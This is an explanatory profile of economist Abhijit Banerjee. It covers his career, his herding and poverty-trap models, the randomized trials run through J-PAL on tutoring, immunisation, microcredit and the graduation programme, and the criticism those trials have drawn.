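# Abhijit Banerjee: career, research and public views

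## How did Banerjee become an economist, and what did he work on first?

Abhijit Vinayak Banerjee (born 1961) is an Indian-born American economist who studies poverty and the programmes meant to reduce it. He co-founded J-PAL, a research network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics with Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer. Since July 2026 he has held a chair at the University of Zurich alongside a part-time post at MIT.

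Banerjee works in development economics, the study of why some people and countries are poor and what changes that. The field took shape in the mid-twentieth century, when newly independent states such as India took advice from Western economists. Most of these advisers thought that fast growth would end poverty and that governments had to coordinate the investment needed for it. *The Grand Experimenters*, a profile of the three laureates in the Indian magazine Open, describes how that school lost its standing. Growth in India was disappointing, and the early development economists had few formal models at a time when the profession increasingly wanted them. By the 1980s, when Banerjee was a student, the subject was out of fashion.

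Banerjee started as a theorist. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, went through his publications in 2019 and counted about 50 before the first mention of an experiment. He later became known for using the randomized controlled trial (RCT), a test in which chance decides who gets a programme, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the programme. For example, a plain comparison of schoolchildren who take deworming pills with those who don't might only pick up the effect of having careful parents. If a lottery decides who gets the pills and the groups are large, careful parents will be about equally common in both.

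### From Kolkata to Harvard

Banerjee's parents, Dipak and Nirmala, were both economists. They met at the London School of Economics, and Dipak went on to head the economics department at Presidency College in Kolkata (then Calcutta), widely thought the best place in India to study the subject. In *An accidental economist*, his autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, Banerjee recalls deciding that economics was the one field to avoid, because his father often talked about how brilliant his students were and Banerjee saw nothing to gain from being compared with them.

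Banerjee's family lived next door to one of Kolkata's biggest slums. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Abhijit Banerjee* (2019), he recalls slightly resenting that he had to go to a boring school each day while the children he played marbles with kept playing. His parents explained that these were poor people whose lives were very different from his. He says the economic theory he learned later "really said nothing about why the poor would be different", and that he became more of an economist in trying to connect the two. He was looking back in the week of the prize, and his career actually had little to do with poverty for many years.

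Banerjee began studying mathematics at the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata but left after a week. He recalled that it felt like a monastery, with classes from early morning until dusk, a few dozen problems to solve before the next day, and classmates who were baffled by his jokes. His mother told Open magazine that he left because he disliked the long daily journey. Deadlines for most other courses had passed by then, but he could still apply to study economics at Presidency College, as several of his friends were doing. His father was one of his teachers there, and Banerjee received his BSc from the University of Calcutta in 1981.

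For his master's degree, Banerjee chose Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU) in Delhi over the more prestigious Delhi School of Economics. A young lecturer from the Delhi School had put him off by praising it as a sure route to an American doctorate. JNU was famous for student politics and Marxist economics, and he hoped Marxism would inspire him in a way textbook economics had not. Instead, he found it much like the other economics he had met, with some assumptions changed, and he wanted to know how anyone would check whether the new assumptions were better.

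He learned more from the other students. In *Abhijit Banerjee*, an interview by Sarkar and Balakrishnan (2019) for a Kolkata newspaper, he says that Presidency had been entirely upper-caste and middle-class, and that he had "zero sense of caste" until he was 20. He had played carrom with poor people in Kolkata but had not discussed economics or politics with them. At JNU some of his fellow students were very poor, and one of the best was the son of a small farmer.

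He completed the MA in 1983. By then he had applied to three American universities, including Harvard, which he knew from the film *Love Story*. He was then jailed in Delhi's Tihar jail after a student demonstration, on charges he calls quite unfair, and people assured him that the Americans would now refuse him a visa. He was slightly relieved and applied for jobs with charities, but he got the visa.

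At Harvard he was behind his classmates and learned, he says, to work hard. He skipped most of the econometrics, the statistical side of the subject, and still regrets it. Development economics at the time meant large computer models of whole economies, and after a couple of lectures on computational methods he turned to other fields. Working as a research assistant to Jeffrey Sachs, who was then advising governments in Latin America, convinced him that "Development was not for me."

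Banerjee enjoyed theory, especially theory that explains something practical with a small model. He took his ideas to Eric Maskin, a theorist newly arrived from MIT, who patiently refuted most of them. One idea, about how rumours spread, held up, and within days he had turned it into a paper he could show to employers. His thesis, *Essays on Information Economics*, belongs to the branch of economics that studies what happens when people must act on partial knowledge and others know things they do not.

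Banerjee received his doctorate from Harvard in 1988. The Nobel site's short profile, *Abhijit Banerjee*, mistakenly gives 1998, but his own *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), the academic family tree at RePEc Genealogy and the biography from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings all give 1988. According to the CV, he was an assistant professor at Princeton from 1988 to 1992 and at Harvard from 1992 to 1993. He then moved to MIT, where he became a full professor in 1996.

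### The restaurant and the crowd

While at Princeton, Banerjee lived in Manhattan and commuted by train. He noticed that on some days a long queue formed at the wrong spot on the platform, and people who had not joined it got the seats because the doors opened somewhere else. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) was his explanation of why so many people would make the same mistake at once. It became his most cited paper and, by his own account, built his career.

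The paper opens with an example that Banerjee credits to an anonymous referee. Two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B, stand side by side. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. A hundred people arrive one at a time, each with a private tip favouring one restaurant. The tips can be wrong, but all are equally reliable. Each person can see where earlier diners went but not what tips they had. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person with a tip for A arrives first.

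The first diner goes to A, since the general odds and her own tip both favor it. The second diner has a tip for B, but she can work out from the first diner's choice that the first diner's tip was for A. The two tips are equally good, so they cancel, and she also goes to A because the general odds favor it 51 to 49.

The second diner would have gone to A whichever tip she had, since a tip for A would only have strengthened the case, so the others learn nothing from her choice. The third diner therefore knows exactly what the second one knew and also goes to A. So do the other 97, although the hundred tips together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second diner had followed her own tip, the third would have known of one tip for each restaurant. With her own tip for B, she would have gone there, and the rest would have followed.

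Each diner makes the best choice she can with what she knows, but the people behind her lose the information her choice might have given them. Banerjee calls this the herd externality. An externality is a harm or benefit to someone other than the person making the decision.

The 99-to-1 split is an extreme case, but a crowd can also go wrong under ordinary luck. Suppose each tip is right 70 percent of the time. If B is the better restaurant, there is a 30 percent chance that the first diner gets a bad tip and starts a crowd at A. If she goes to B, a crowd forms there right away only if the second diner also has a tip for B. Otherwise the second diner goes to A and the third starts afresh. The crowd ends up at the wrong restaurant about 38 percent of the time when B is better and 11 percent of the time when A is, or roughly 24 percent overall. A diner who relied only on her own tip would be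 wrong 30 percent of the time, so copying does help the average diner. But pooling a hundred tips would identify the better restaurant almost every time.

Banerjee's formal model replaces the two restaurants with a continuous line of options, only one of which pays anything. Each person receives a signal with probability α. A signal is right with probability β, and a wrong one points to a random spot on the line. The model breaks ties in whichever way produces the least herding, so the herding that remains does not depend on a favorable tie-breaking rule.

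Suppose the first two people have chosen the same option and the third has a signal pointing elsewhere. The third knows that the first had a signal, because by convention a first mover without one picks the zero end of the line. That signal is as likely to be right as her own. The second person either had no signal and copied the first, or had a signal that agreed. Two wrong signals practically never land on the same spot, so agreement would prove the first person right. Because of this possibility, the odds in favour of the crowd's option against the third person's own are (1 − α + αβ) to (1 − α), which is always better than even, so she joins the crowd. From then on, only someone whose signal matches an option already chosen will follow her own signal.

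A large population does not cure the problem. For nobody at all to find the right option, the first person with a signal must be wrong, and then somebody without a signal must come along before anybody with a correct one. The probability of that is

(1 − β) × (1 − α) / (1 − α + αβ).

If each person has a one-half chance of receiving a signal (α) and each signal has a one-half chance of being right (β), the probability that nobody finds the right answer is one third, however many people there are. If the same people chose without watching each other, about a quarter would find the right answer, and in a big enough population at least one person almost certainly would.

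Hiding information can therefore make people better off, which is the paper's oddest result. If the first several people cannot see each other's choices, they have to rely on their own signals. Two of them will choose the same option only if both are right, so everyone who comes later can safely copy a choice that two of them share. People gain on average, before they know their place in the queue, but those who go early lose the chance to copy. Extra rewards for being first, as in academic research or patents, also discourage herding. Such rewards are hard to imagine for diners choosing a restaurant, and Banerjee doubts that society can always arrange them.

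How much of real life works this way is less clear. The result depends on choices being crude, as when a diner can go only to A or B and neither choice shows how sure she was. Banerjee points out that if people could adjust the size of a bet to the strength of their evidence, those who chose after them could often work out what they knew, and the herd would break up. In *On the Robustness of Herds*, Chari and Kehoe (2002) treat this as one of two seemingly devastating critiques of such models in finance. The other is that investors can also see market prices. Chari and Kehoe argue that herds can still form despite both, once the model drops the assumption that investors move in a fixed order.

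In the restaurant example, the hundredth diner with a tip for B still puts the chance that A is better at only 51 percent, because a rational diner knows that the queue adds no information after the first person in it. Open suggests that the paper can explain political polarisation and trolling on social media. That seems a stretch, because those crowds tend to be very sure of themselves, while the diners are barely persuaded that A is better.

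### Wealth, credit and who gets to be an employer

Banerjee came to study poverty through Andrew Newman, a fellow student at Harvard. There they began working on poverty traps, in which being poor itself prevents a person from earning or saving enough to escape poverty. Their best-known paper, *Occupational Choice and the Process of Development* (1993), showed how one country could stay richer than another permanently, even if both had the same technology and saving habits, because wealth was distributed differently within them at the start. Under standard growth theory, such countries should end up equally rich.

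The argument starts from the risk that a borrower will run off with the money. The punishment if caught is much the same for everyone, but the temptation grows with the size of the loan, and poor people need larger loans to start the same business. So lenders turn away anyone below a certain level of wealth, however much interest they offer. Those people have to work for others or scrape by on their own, however able they are. The number of people in this position affects wages, which affect how much parents can leave to their children, and those inheritances determine who can start a business in the next generation.

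The original model is hard to follow in full. Maitreesh Ghatak, one of Banerjee's first doctoral students, later simplified it with Neville Jiang in *A simple model of inequality, occupational choice, and development* (2002). Some invented numbers can illustrate the simpler version. Suppose a person working alone on the land produces 1. A firm needs 3 of capital and two people, an owner and a worker, and produces 10, which leaves 7 to share after the cost of the capital. Nobody can borrow, and savings earn no interest. Each generation adds its earnings to its inheritance, spends half and leaves the other half to its children.

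In a hypothetical country of 100 families, 60 have less than the 3 units of wealth needed to start a firm. There are more would-be workers than employers, so workers bid the wage down to 1, which is what they could earn on the land. A worker who inherited nothing leaves 0.5, her child leaves 0.75, and the family's wealth rises towards 1 but never gets near 3. Each owner earns 6 in a generation, and the owning families' wealth settles at 6. In every generation, forty firms operate, twenty people stay on the land, and income averages 3 per head, unless something outside the model changes.

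If instead only 40 of the 100 families start out poor, employers compete for workers and the wage rises to 3.5, where owning a firm pays no better than working in one. The first generation of a family that began with nothing now leaves 1.75, the second about 2.6 and the third just over 3, so the fourth inherits enough to start a firm. Everyone ends up with wealth of 3.5, and income averages 3.5 per head. The two countries have the same technology and thrift, and differ only in how many families started out poor.

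A single redistribution can therefore have permanent effects. Once the first country's economy has settled, moving 2 units from the rich to each of 11 poor families would leave fewer than half the population below the threshold. This one-time transfer would cost the rich less than a tenth of their wealth, and wages would jump to 3.5 and stay there. In an ordinary growth model, the effects of such a transfer would fade over the generations.

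The outcome in this invented example depends on what a firm costs. If it cost 5 instead of 3, even owners paying the lowest wage could not leave their children enough to replace it, and everyone would end up back on the land, whatever the starting point. If it cost less than 1, every family would eventually save enough to start one. The starting point matters only at costs between these extremes. Ghatak and Jiang also find that better technology does not always help, since a more productive subsistence sector can push up wages and hold back the growth of firms.

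Banerjee and Newman's own version adds a middle option, self-employment with a little capital. Besides the split between prosperity and stagnation, the 1990 version of *Occupational Choice and the Process of Development* therefore describes a second kind of divergence: one economy may develop widespread cottage industry while another, with a different initial distribution of wealth, develops factories and wage labour. Because the model is more complex, its results are limited to examples. Ghatak and Jiang note that the original gives no general rule for when starting conditions matter, and that even in its examples a larger share of poor people does not always mean a lower income in the end.

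The model also could not show whether any actual village or country was in such a trap. Banerjee came to work on that question almost by chance. When he returned to Harvard in 1992, others were already teaching the theory courses, and a colleague, Andrei Shleifer, asked what else he would like to teach. On an impulse he said development, a subject he had never studied. He admits that his main qualification was a theory paper with the word in its title. He continued to teach the subject at MIT. The more he read of the existing empirical work, the less he trusted it, because so much of it seemed designed to show that markets delivered efficient outcomes. He decided that the field needed new data, "collected with the relevant theory in mind", and began gathering some with two of his first doctoral students, Ghatak and Kaivan Munshi.

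## Why did he turn to field experiments, and do they answer the critics?

Banerjee could not establish cause and effect from better data alone. He found a way to do so through Michael Kremer, a young macroeconomist whom he had talked into teaching development at MIT. Around 1995 Kremer wondered aloud why economists didn't run randomized controlled trials, and Banerjee learned that Kremer was already running one. Banerjee went home, thought hard about it and "was entirely persuaded". In 1996 he began organising his first trial and got Kremer to join him.

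In his Nobel lecture, *Field Experiments and the Practice of Economics*, Banerjee (2019) recalls that most colleagues reacted to his field experiments with "puzzled tolerance". They admired the effort but were puzzled because he already had a successful career in theory, and the franker ones asked whether trials were economics at all.

Banerjee thinks trials suit a theorist particularly well. He values being able to "design your treatment to follow what's inside your head", as he puts it in Conversations with Tyler's *Abhijit Banerjee on Theory, Practice, and India* (2019). If a programme fails, the researcher can guess why, change that one part and try again. Someone working with existing data has to hope that the right thing happened to vary. Banerjee calls the usual argument for trials, that they give unbiased estimates (right on average), "a red herring", since other methods may do so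 too.

### An envelope from MIT

Esther Duflo became Banerjee's closest collaborator. He had rejected her application to MIT's doctoral programme, but the economist Thomas Piketty rescued it. Banerjee taught her in 1995, and she soon asked to work as his research assistant.

J-PAL began when MIT, wanting to keep three of its economists, offered Banerjee, Duflo and their colleague Sendhil Mullainathan $100,000 each for research. They pooled the money and founded the Poverty Action Lab in 2003. Bengt Holmström, the head of the economics department, and Susan Hockfield, MIT's new president, backed it. Hockfield's interest brought in the Saudi businessman Mohammed Jameel as a donor, and his endowment in 2005 gave the lab its present name, the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab. Rachel Glennerster left a well-paid job at the International Monetary Fund to run it. Banerjee takes credit for persuading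 her, but for no other part of J-PAL's success.

J-PAL gives grants for trials, hires and manages survey teams, trains researchers and officials, and takes results to governments. In 2012 it helped the American Economic Association set up a public registry where researchers can record their planned analysis before the data come in, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. J-PAL has more than 400 staff and seven regional offices, and in 2020 its network included about 500 researchers.

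### Tutors in Vadodara and Mumbai

In earlier trials, textbooks, flip charts and extra teachers had no effect on average test scores. Banerjee ran one of these trials with Kremer and Suraj Jacob in rural Rajasthan. The textbooks did help pupils who were already doing well, so perhaps the lessons were too hard for everyone else. *Remedying Education* (Banerjee, Cole and colleagues, 2007) tested whether help aimed at the weakest pupils would work better.

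Pratham, an Indian education charity, hired young local women who had finished secondary school. It trained them for two weeks and paid them $10 to $15 a month, less than a tenth of a new teacher's salary. Each tutor took 15 to 20 struggling children out of class for two hours of the four-hour school day and went over basic reading and arithmetic.

A lottery decided which grade in each school got the tutor. In Vadodara, half the schools got one for grade 3 and half for grade 4, and they swapped the next year. Third-graders in schools where the tutor worked with grade 4 served as the comparison for third-graders who had a tutor. The trial covered 98 government schools in Vadodara in the first year and all 122 in the second, plus 77 schools in Mumbai under a similar design. The main estimates use test results from about 12,900 children in the first year and 21,900 in the second.

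Scores rose by 0.14 standard deviations more with a tutor than without one in the first year, and by 0.28 more in the second. A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread, so researchers can use it to compare gains across different tests. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.28 moves a pupil from the middle to ahead of about 61 percent of the others.

These averages include classmates who stayed with the regular teacher. The researchers estimate that children who went to the tutor gained about 0.6 standard deviations. They found no clear benefit for those who stayed behind in a smaller class, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest one. The team also tested mathematics games on school computers in Vadodara. These raised maths scores by 0.35 and 0.47 standard deviations in successive years, but cost about $15 a pupil, compared with $2.25 for the tutors.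 In the published paper, the cost of tutoring is $0.67 per standard deviation gained, but J-PAL has since corrected this to $0.67 per tenth of a standard deviation.

A year after the tutors left Vadodara, most of the gain had faded. The average advantage was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, and only the weakest third of pupils kept a lead, of about 0.10. The children may have forgotten what they learned, or they may have tried harder on the earlier tests because they were grateful for the attention. The trial could not separate these explanations.

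Delivery was also a problem, because in the second year a third of the Mumbai schools due a tutor never got one. The maths advantage across all the schools due a tutor was 0.20, and the researchers estimated it at 0.32 for schools that had one. A government deciding whether to adopt the programme would need both figures, because some of its own tutors would also fail to turn up.

### Lentils in Udaipur

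In rural Udaipur, in Rajasthan, fewer than 2 percent of young children had received all the basic vaccines, although the government offered them free. A full course takes at least five visits, and on a given workday 45 percent of the nurses in charge were absent. In *Improving immunisation coverage in rural India* (2010), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues asked how much of the problem came from unreliable supply and how much from weak demand among parents.

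The researchers worked with Seva Mandir, a local charity, and used a computer to sort 134 villages at random:

- Thirty villages got a monthly immunisation camp with a nurse who reliably turned up.
- Thirty got the same camp plus a gift: a kilogram of lentils for each vaccination, worth about three quarters of a day's wage, and a set of metal plates for finishing the course.
- The other 74 got no camp and kept the ordinary government service.

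They randomized whole villages because giving lentils to one family and refusing them to its neighbours could have caused resentment. About 18 months later they surveyed children aged one to three.

| Villages | Children surveyed | Fully immunised |
|---|---|---|
| No camp | 860 | 6% |
| Reliable camp | 379 | 18% |
| Reliable camp and gift | 382 | 39% |

Immunisation reached 39 percent in villages where Seva Mandir ran camps and gave out lentils, 18 percent in villages with camps alone, and 6 percent in villages with no camp. Chance decided which villages got the lentils, and both groups with camps had the same nurses, the same schedule and the same social workers encouraging parents. The 21-point difference between those two groups is therefore the estimate of what the lentils added. The reliable camp on its own added 12 points. Without the camp-only villages, Seva Mandir might have credited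 the lentils with the full 33-point difference from villages with no camp, although part of it came from having a nurse who showed up. If it had only compared the lentil villages before and after, it might have credited the lentils with the whole 37-point rise from under 2 percent.

With only 30 villages in each group, luck could still have affected the comparison, so the researchers give a range for each rate: 11 to 23 percent for camps alone and 30 to 47 percent for camps with the gift. The ranges don't overlap, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

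About three quarters of children got at least one injection in both kinds of camp village. The gift of lentils made its difference later, by keeping families from dropping out. Parents who feared vaccines would have stayed away from the start, so Banerjee and colleagues suggest that these parents had no strong objection and kept putting off a slightly inconvenient errand. The trial does not rule out a plainer reading, that the lentils roughly compensated mothers for their time.

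The gift also lowered the cost per fully immunised child to $27.94, compared with $55.83 without it, because the nurse's salary covered more children. The paper's abstract swaps the two costs, but its main text and J-PAL's summary match the figures given here.

No village had lentils without a reliable nurse, so the trial cannot show what lentils would do on their own. Most families had no vaccination card, so the main results rely on mothers' memories, although checks against clinic records and vaccination scars supported them. The researchers warn that the effect could be smaller where more children already get their vaccines.

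In The BMJ's *All rapid responses*, Deepak MG and Anant Bhan objected to the trial itself. They argued that children in the 74 villages without camps could have died of preventable diseases while the study ran, and that camps held afterwards would come too late for them. The researchers needed those villages to learn what the camps achieved, though they could measure the effect of the lentils by comparing the two kinds of camp. The objection is more serious if Seva Mandir could have run camps in more villages at the time.

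### Loans in Hyderabad

Microcredit, or small loans to poor people who can't borrow from banks, had a reputation in the 2000s as a way out of poverty. It was also a natural subject for Banerjee, whose early model with Andrew Newman explained lasting poverty partly by poor people's inability to borrow. In *The Miracle of Microfinance* (2015), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues tested microcredit in 104 poor neighbourhoods of Hyderabad. The lender Spandana opened branches in 52 of them, chosen at random, and lent to women in groups, without business training. The researchers surveyed 6,850 households 12 to 18 months after lending began.

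Existing small businesses invested more and made more profit. Households bought more durable goods and spent less on "temptation goods". But their total consumption did not rise significantly, and the researchers found no significant change in health, education or women's empowerment. Two years later, when the comparison neighbourhoods had microcredit too, Banerjee and colleagues found very few differences between the two groups. *The Miracle of Microfinance* (Duflo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the average business was no more profitable by then, although profits had risen among the most profitable businesses.

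The trial could give only an imprecise measure of what a loan does to the person who takes it. Other lenders were free to enter the comparison neighbourhoods, and borrowing was only 8.4 percentage points higher where Spandana had opened. If each additional borrower had gained 1,000 rupees a month and nobody else had gained anything, the neighbourhood average would have risen by 84 rupees. The trial could therefore have missed a useful benefit to some borrowers. It is better evidence against the larger hope that microcredit would transform poor neighbourhoods within a couple of years.

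Other trials found much the same. In his Nobel lecture, Banerjee cites work by Rachael Meager that pools microcredit trials from very different places and finds that the effect on the average beneficiary's earnings was similar in each and "at best, quite small". This is consistent with his early model, in which a small loan might not be enough for a firm to reach its minimum size. He said on Conversations with Tyler that too much effort goes into making tiny businesses slightly bigger instead of picking the best and making them much bigger, which he thinks is needed, but he did not see a way to do it.

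### The critics

Angus Deaton, the 2015 Nobel laureate in economics, studied health care in rural Rajasthan with Banerjee and Duflo. He later became one of the best-known critics of the movement they led, often writing with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Deaton and Cartwright object to the common belief that trials always provide the strongest evidence, according to *Rebels in Disguise*, a critical history of the trials movement. A lottery makes two groups alike on average over many draws, but in any single trial they can differ by chance. Even a perfect trial gives only an average effect for one place and one organisation. Whether the result holds elsewhere, which economists call external validity, depends on local conditions that the trial may not reveal.

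Lant Pritchett, a development economist who spent years at the World Bank, objects that researchers who run field experiments study questions that are too small. He argues that the countries that escaped mass poverty did so mainly because their whole economies grew. An economy growing at 6 percent a year doubles its income in about 12 years, and no tutoring scheme raises incomes by nearly that much. Researchers can randomly choose which villages get a program, but they can't randomly assign national economic policy, so Pritchett fears that trials draw talent and money towards what is easy to test.

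Banerjee agrees that trials can't show where China is headed or whether it would have grown faster with a more conventional market economy, since there is no second China to compare it with. But he argues that other methods can't either, and he considers comparisons between countries nearly worthless for policy. When Tyler Cowen asked him how well economists understand growth, he replied, "I think they don't understand it." Pritchett could accept all of this and still prefer to study growth, because if it matters as much as he thinks, even a slightly better guess about it could be worth more than many good trials.

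Banerjee has a stronger case when he disputes what counts as a big question. One example is whether the very poor are unproductive by nature or stuck in a poverty trap. His work with Newman could describe such a trap but not detect one. Researchers in seven countries tested a programme that gave extremely poor families an asset such as livestock, temporary income support and about 18 months of coaching. Up to three years after the help stopped, participating families were better off than the comparison group in every country except Honduras, where an epidemic killed the chickens they had been given. In India and Bangladesh the gains lasted at least ten years from the start of the programme.

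Lasting gains are consistent with a poverty trap, but they could also occur because a family's cow keeps producing milk. To test for a trap, Clare Balboni and colleagues looked in the Bangladesh data for a level of wealth below which families slide back and above which they pull ahead. They found such a threshold, and relatively few families were near it, as expected if families move away from it in both directions.

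### Trials as tests of theory

Banerjee answers critics who say trials show what works but not why by arguing that a good trial can test the explanation too. Economists usually assume that people who get richer without working for it will work less. In Ghana, his team offered paid work making cloth bags to some families in the asset programme and some in the comparison group. The team supplied the materials, so families in the programme could not do better just by buying equipment. The programme families spent as much time on the bags as the comparison families and produced more, even though they also had a new business to run. Banerjee concludes that being less poor made work feel less burdensome. It may have made people less anxious or more forward-looking, but the experiment does not show which.

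In another example, Banerjee returned to the subject of his early work, rumours and herds. In theory, the best way to spread news through a village is to tell the people with the best-connected friends. In Karnataka, he and his colleagues instead asked villagers who was good at spreading news, then told those "gossips" about a mobile-phone raffle. Nearly three times as many people heard about it as when the researchers told other villagers. Childhood vaccination in Haryana was a harder test. There, gossips persuaded twice as many additional parents as randomly chosen or widely trusted villagers did.

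Banerjee also answers the objection about external validity this way. He says researchers generalise a concept, not a particular programme, by trying the concept in new places and adjusting it. Duflo makes a similar point in her own Nobel lecture, *Field Experiments and the practice of Economics* (2019), where she calls the jump from one small trial to full-scale adoption "the strawman".

### From tutors to Teaching at the Right Level

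The tutoring programme is a good test of that answer, because the researchers and Pratham kept working on it for about a decade. In 2007 Banerjee and colleagues wrote that it could "easily be brought to scale". The idea they took from it became known as Teaching at the Right Level, which means grouping children by what they can already do, whatever their age or grade, and teaching from there.

Scaling it up was not easy. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2017) reports several designs that had no effect within the regular school system. In Bihar and Uttarakhand, Pratham gave government teachers training and materials, but this did little for pupils during the school year. Government teachers in Bihar did raise scores when they used the method in a summer camp. They could evidently teach this way, but during term they had a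 syllabus to finish.

The next versions took account of that. In Haryana, schools set aside part of the day for the method, regrouped children by level and had supervisors check on the teachers. In Uttar Pradesh, Pratham's staff ran short periods of intensive teaching inside government schools. Banerjee and colleagues found that both versions raised learning. The Haryana result is better evidence that a government can run the method itself, because government teachers gave the lessons there, while the Uttar Pradesh version still depended on Pratham.

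Retesting worked much as Banerjee says it should. It exposed the failures, helped explain them and led to versions that succeeded. But Deaton and Cartwright's warning was right about the original trial, which gave little hint that the method would fail when regular teachers used it during term. Finding that out took years of further trials, all in India, and a large charity willing to have its work fail in public. A government elsewhere with only the 2007 results would have had good reason to try the idea, but no reliable way to know whether its own schools could carry it out.

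## What do his books argue, and what did the 2019 Nobel prize recognise?

Banerjee and Duflo wrote *Poor Economics* (2011) for general readers, and it won that year's business book award from the Financial Times and Goldman Sachs. Economists were then divided over foreign aid. Jeffrey Sachs, for whom Banerjee had worked at Harvard, argued that malaria, heat and poor soil keep some countries poor and that only a large amount of aid can lift them out of poverty. William Easterly of New York University thought aid mostly stops people from finding their own solutions. Banerjee and Duflo doubt that anyone can settle this in general, so they ask smaller questions that can be answered, such as whether people waste a mosquito net if they get it free. In a Kenyan trial they discuss, pregnant women who got free nets used them as much as women who had paid, but charging 60 US cents cut the share of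 women who took a net by 60 percentage points.

The book's other theme is that poor people usually have reasons for choices that look foolish from outside. In a Moroccan village, Banerjee and Duflo met a man who said he would buy more food if he had more money, yet he owned a television and a DVD player. He told them television mattered more than food. They found his answer sensible, because the village had little work and not much else to do. They accept that poor people make mistakes too. People everywhere put things off, but a rich family gets chlorinated water from the tap, while a poor one may have to remember to add the chlorine every day.

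Sanjay Reddy, an economist at the New School in New York, criticised the whole approach in his review, *Randomise this!* (2012), calling its premises technocratic and its view of politics naive. Banerjee and Duflo do discuss politics, and argue that better-designed programmes can do good even under bad governments. Their argument is plausible when a programme fails through carelessness, as they think many do, but less plausible when powerful people gain from the failure.

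### When is poverty a trap?

In the book, Banerjee and Duflo explain poverty traps with a graph of income today against income tomorrow. If there is a trap, the curve is S-shaped, because people below a certain income get poorer and people above it get richer.

Some invented numbers show the difference. In one village, which has a trap, the income of any family on less than $2 a day moves halfway towards $1 each year, and the income of any family on $2 or more moves halfway towards $3. In a second village, which has no trap, every family's income moves halfway towards $3 each year. Suppose a charity gives a family on $1.80 in each village a goat that lifts its income to $2.20.

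| Income per day | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap, no goat | $1.80 | $1.40 | $1.20 | $1.10 |
| Trap, goat | $2.20 | $2.60 | $2.80 | $2.90 |
| No trap, no goat | $1.80 | $2.40 | $2.70 | $2.85 |
| No trap, goat | $2.20 | $2.60 | $2.80 | $2.90 |

The families with goats do equally well in both villages, so a charity that followed only them could not tell whether it had freed anyone from a trap. It would have to look at the families without goats, who fall further behind each year in the village with a trap but nearly catch up in the other. A gift that raised the family's income by only 10 cents would do no lasting good in either village.

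Banerjee and Duflo think poverty traps exist in some parts of life but not others. Sachs had described a Kenyan farmer whose harvest soared after he received free fertilizer. They ask why the farmer couldn't have bought a little fertilizer, sold the extra crop and bought more the next year. If he could have, he was not in a trap. They also doubt that most poor adults today are too underfed to work their way out of poverty. They find a trap more likely in business, where a tiny shop may earn well on its first few dollars of stock but need a large sum to expand.

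David McKenzie, a World Bank economist, disagreed with Banerjee and Duflo about business in a review on Development Impact, the bank's research blog. His experiment in Sri Lanka had found high returns on small grants to tiny firms, which suggests that owners could grow their firms gradually. Banerjee and Duflo replied that such experiments can't show whether a really large business needs a large sum of capital at once. McKenzie accepted this but thought it mattered little for poverty traps, since the question there is whether people living on less than $1.25 a day can get above that level. The two sides were partly talking about different traps, since a shopkeeper could earn enough to leave extreme poverty and still never be able to open a factory.

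### A big push in six countries

A programme that gave very poor families livestock, income support and coaching let researchers look for a trap more directly. The Bangladeshi charity BRAC designed it, and it is called the graduation programme in the hope that families will "graduate" from extreme poverty. *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015) reports trials of it with 10,495 households across Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru.

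In most places, villagers ranked their neighbours by wealth and staff checked the households ranked poorest. Households were then chosen at random to receive the programme. Each one picked an asset from a list, most often goats, chickens or guinea pigs, worth between $437 and $1,228. (These and the later dollar figures for the programme are adjusted for local prices.) The income support, in food or cash, was meant to keep families from eating or selling the animals, and staff usually visited every week for about two years. Most sites also offered savings accounts and health advice.

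Two years after the programme began, participating families were consuming about 5 percent more than the comparison group, or $4.55 more per person per month. The gain was about the same a year later, after the visits had ended. Assets, income and food security also remained higher on average, though the results were weaker in Peru and especially in Honduras.

The programme cost between $1,455 and $5,962 per household. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that the benefits exceeded the costs everywhere except Honduras. The benefits were a third higher than the costs in Ghana and more than four times the costs in India. But the researchers assume that the third-year gains last forever. In Ghana, the benefits would no longer exceed the costs if those gains shrank by 1.8 percent a year.

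A small gain that lasts doesn't fit the theory well. Banerjee and colleagues write that the effects "do not correspond to our intuitive sense" of liberation from a trap. They suggest that there may be only a "poverty flat", where people stay at whatever level they reach. In the invented villages, a family on $1.80 would stay at $1.80, and a family lifted to $2.20 would stay at $2.20. Alternatively, some families may have escaped while others slid back, leaving a modest average gain. The gain in assets near the top of the range was more than ten times the gain near the bottom, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

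### What happened later

*Long-term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program* (Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma, 2020) followed the Indian families, who lived in West Bengal, for ten years. Only about half of the households offered the programme had accepted it. Some villagers wrongly believed that the charity running it wanted to convert them to Christianity. The figures below include the households that refused, so they probably understate the programme's effect on those who took part.

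| Consumption per person per day | Start | 18 months | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | $1.35 | $1.80 | $2.20 | $2.40 | $2.90 |
| Offered the programme | $1.35 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $3.10 | $3.53 |

The gap widened until year seven, as it would if the programme had lifted families out of a poverty trap. But the comparison families also more than doubled their consumption without the programme, which is hard to reconcile with all of them being trapped. Banerjee and colleagues accept that these families may eventually catch up.

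The extra income came at first from livestock, then increasingly from small businesses, and by year ten largely from wages, including money sent home by relatives working in distant cities. In Banerjee's early model with Andrew Newman, people worked for wages when they had no capital, but here, having some money may have helped families pay for the journey to better-paid work.

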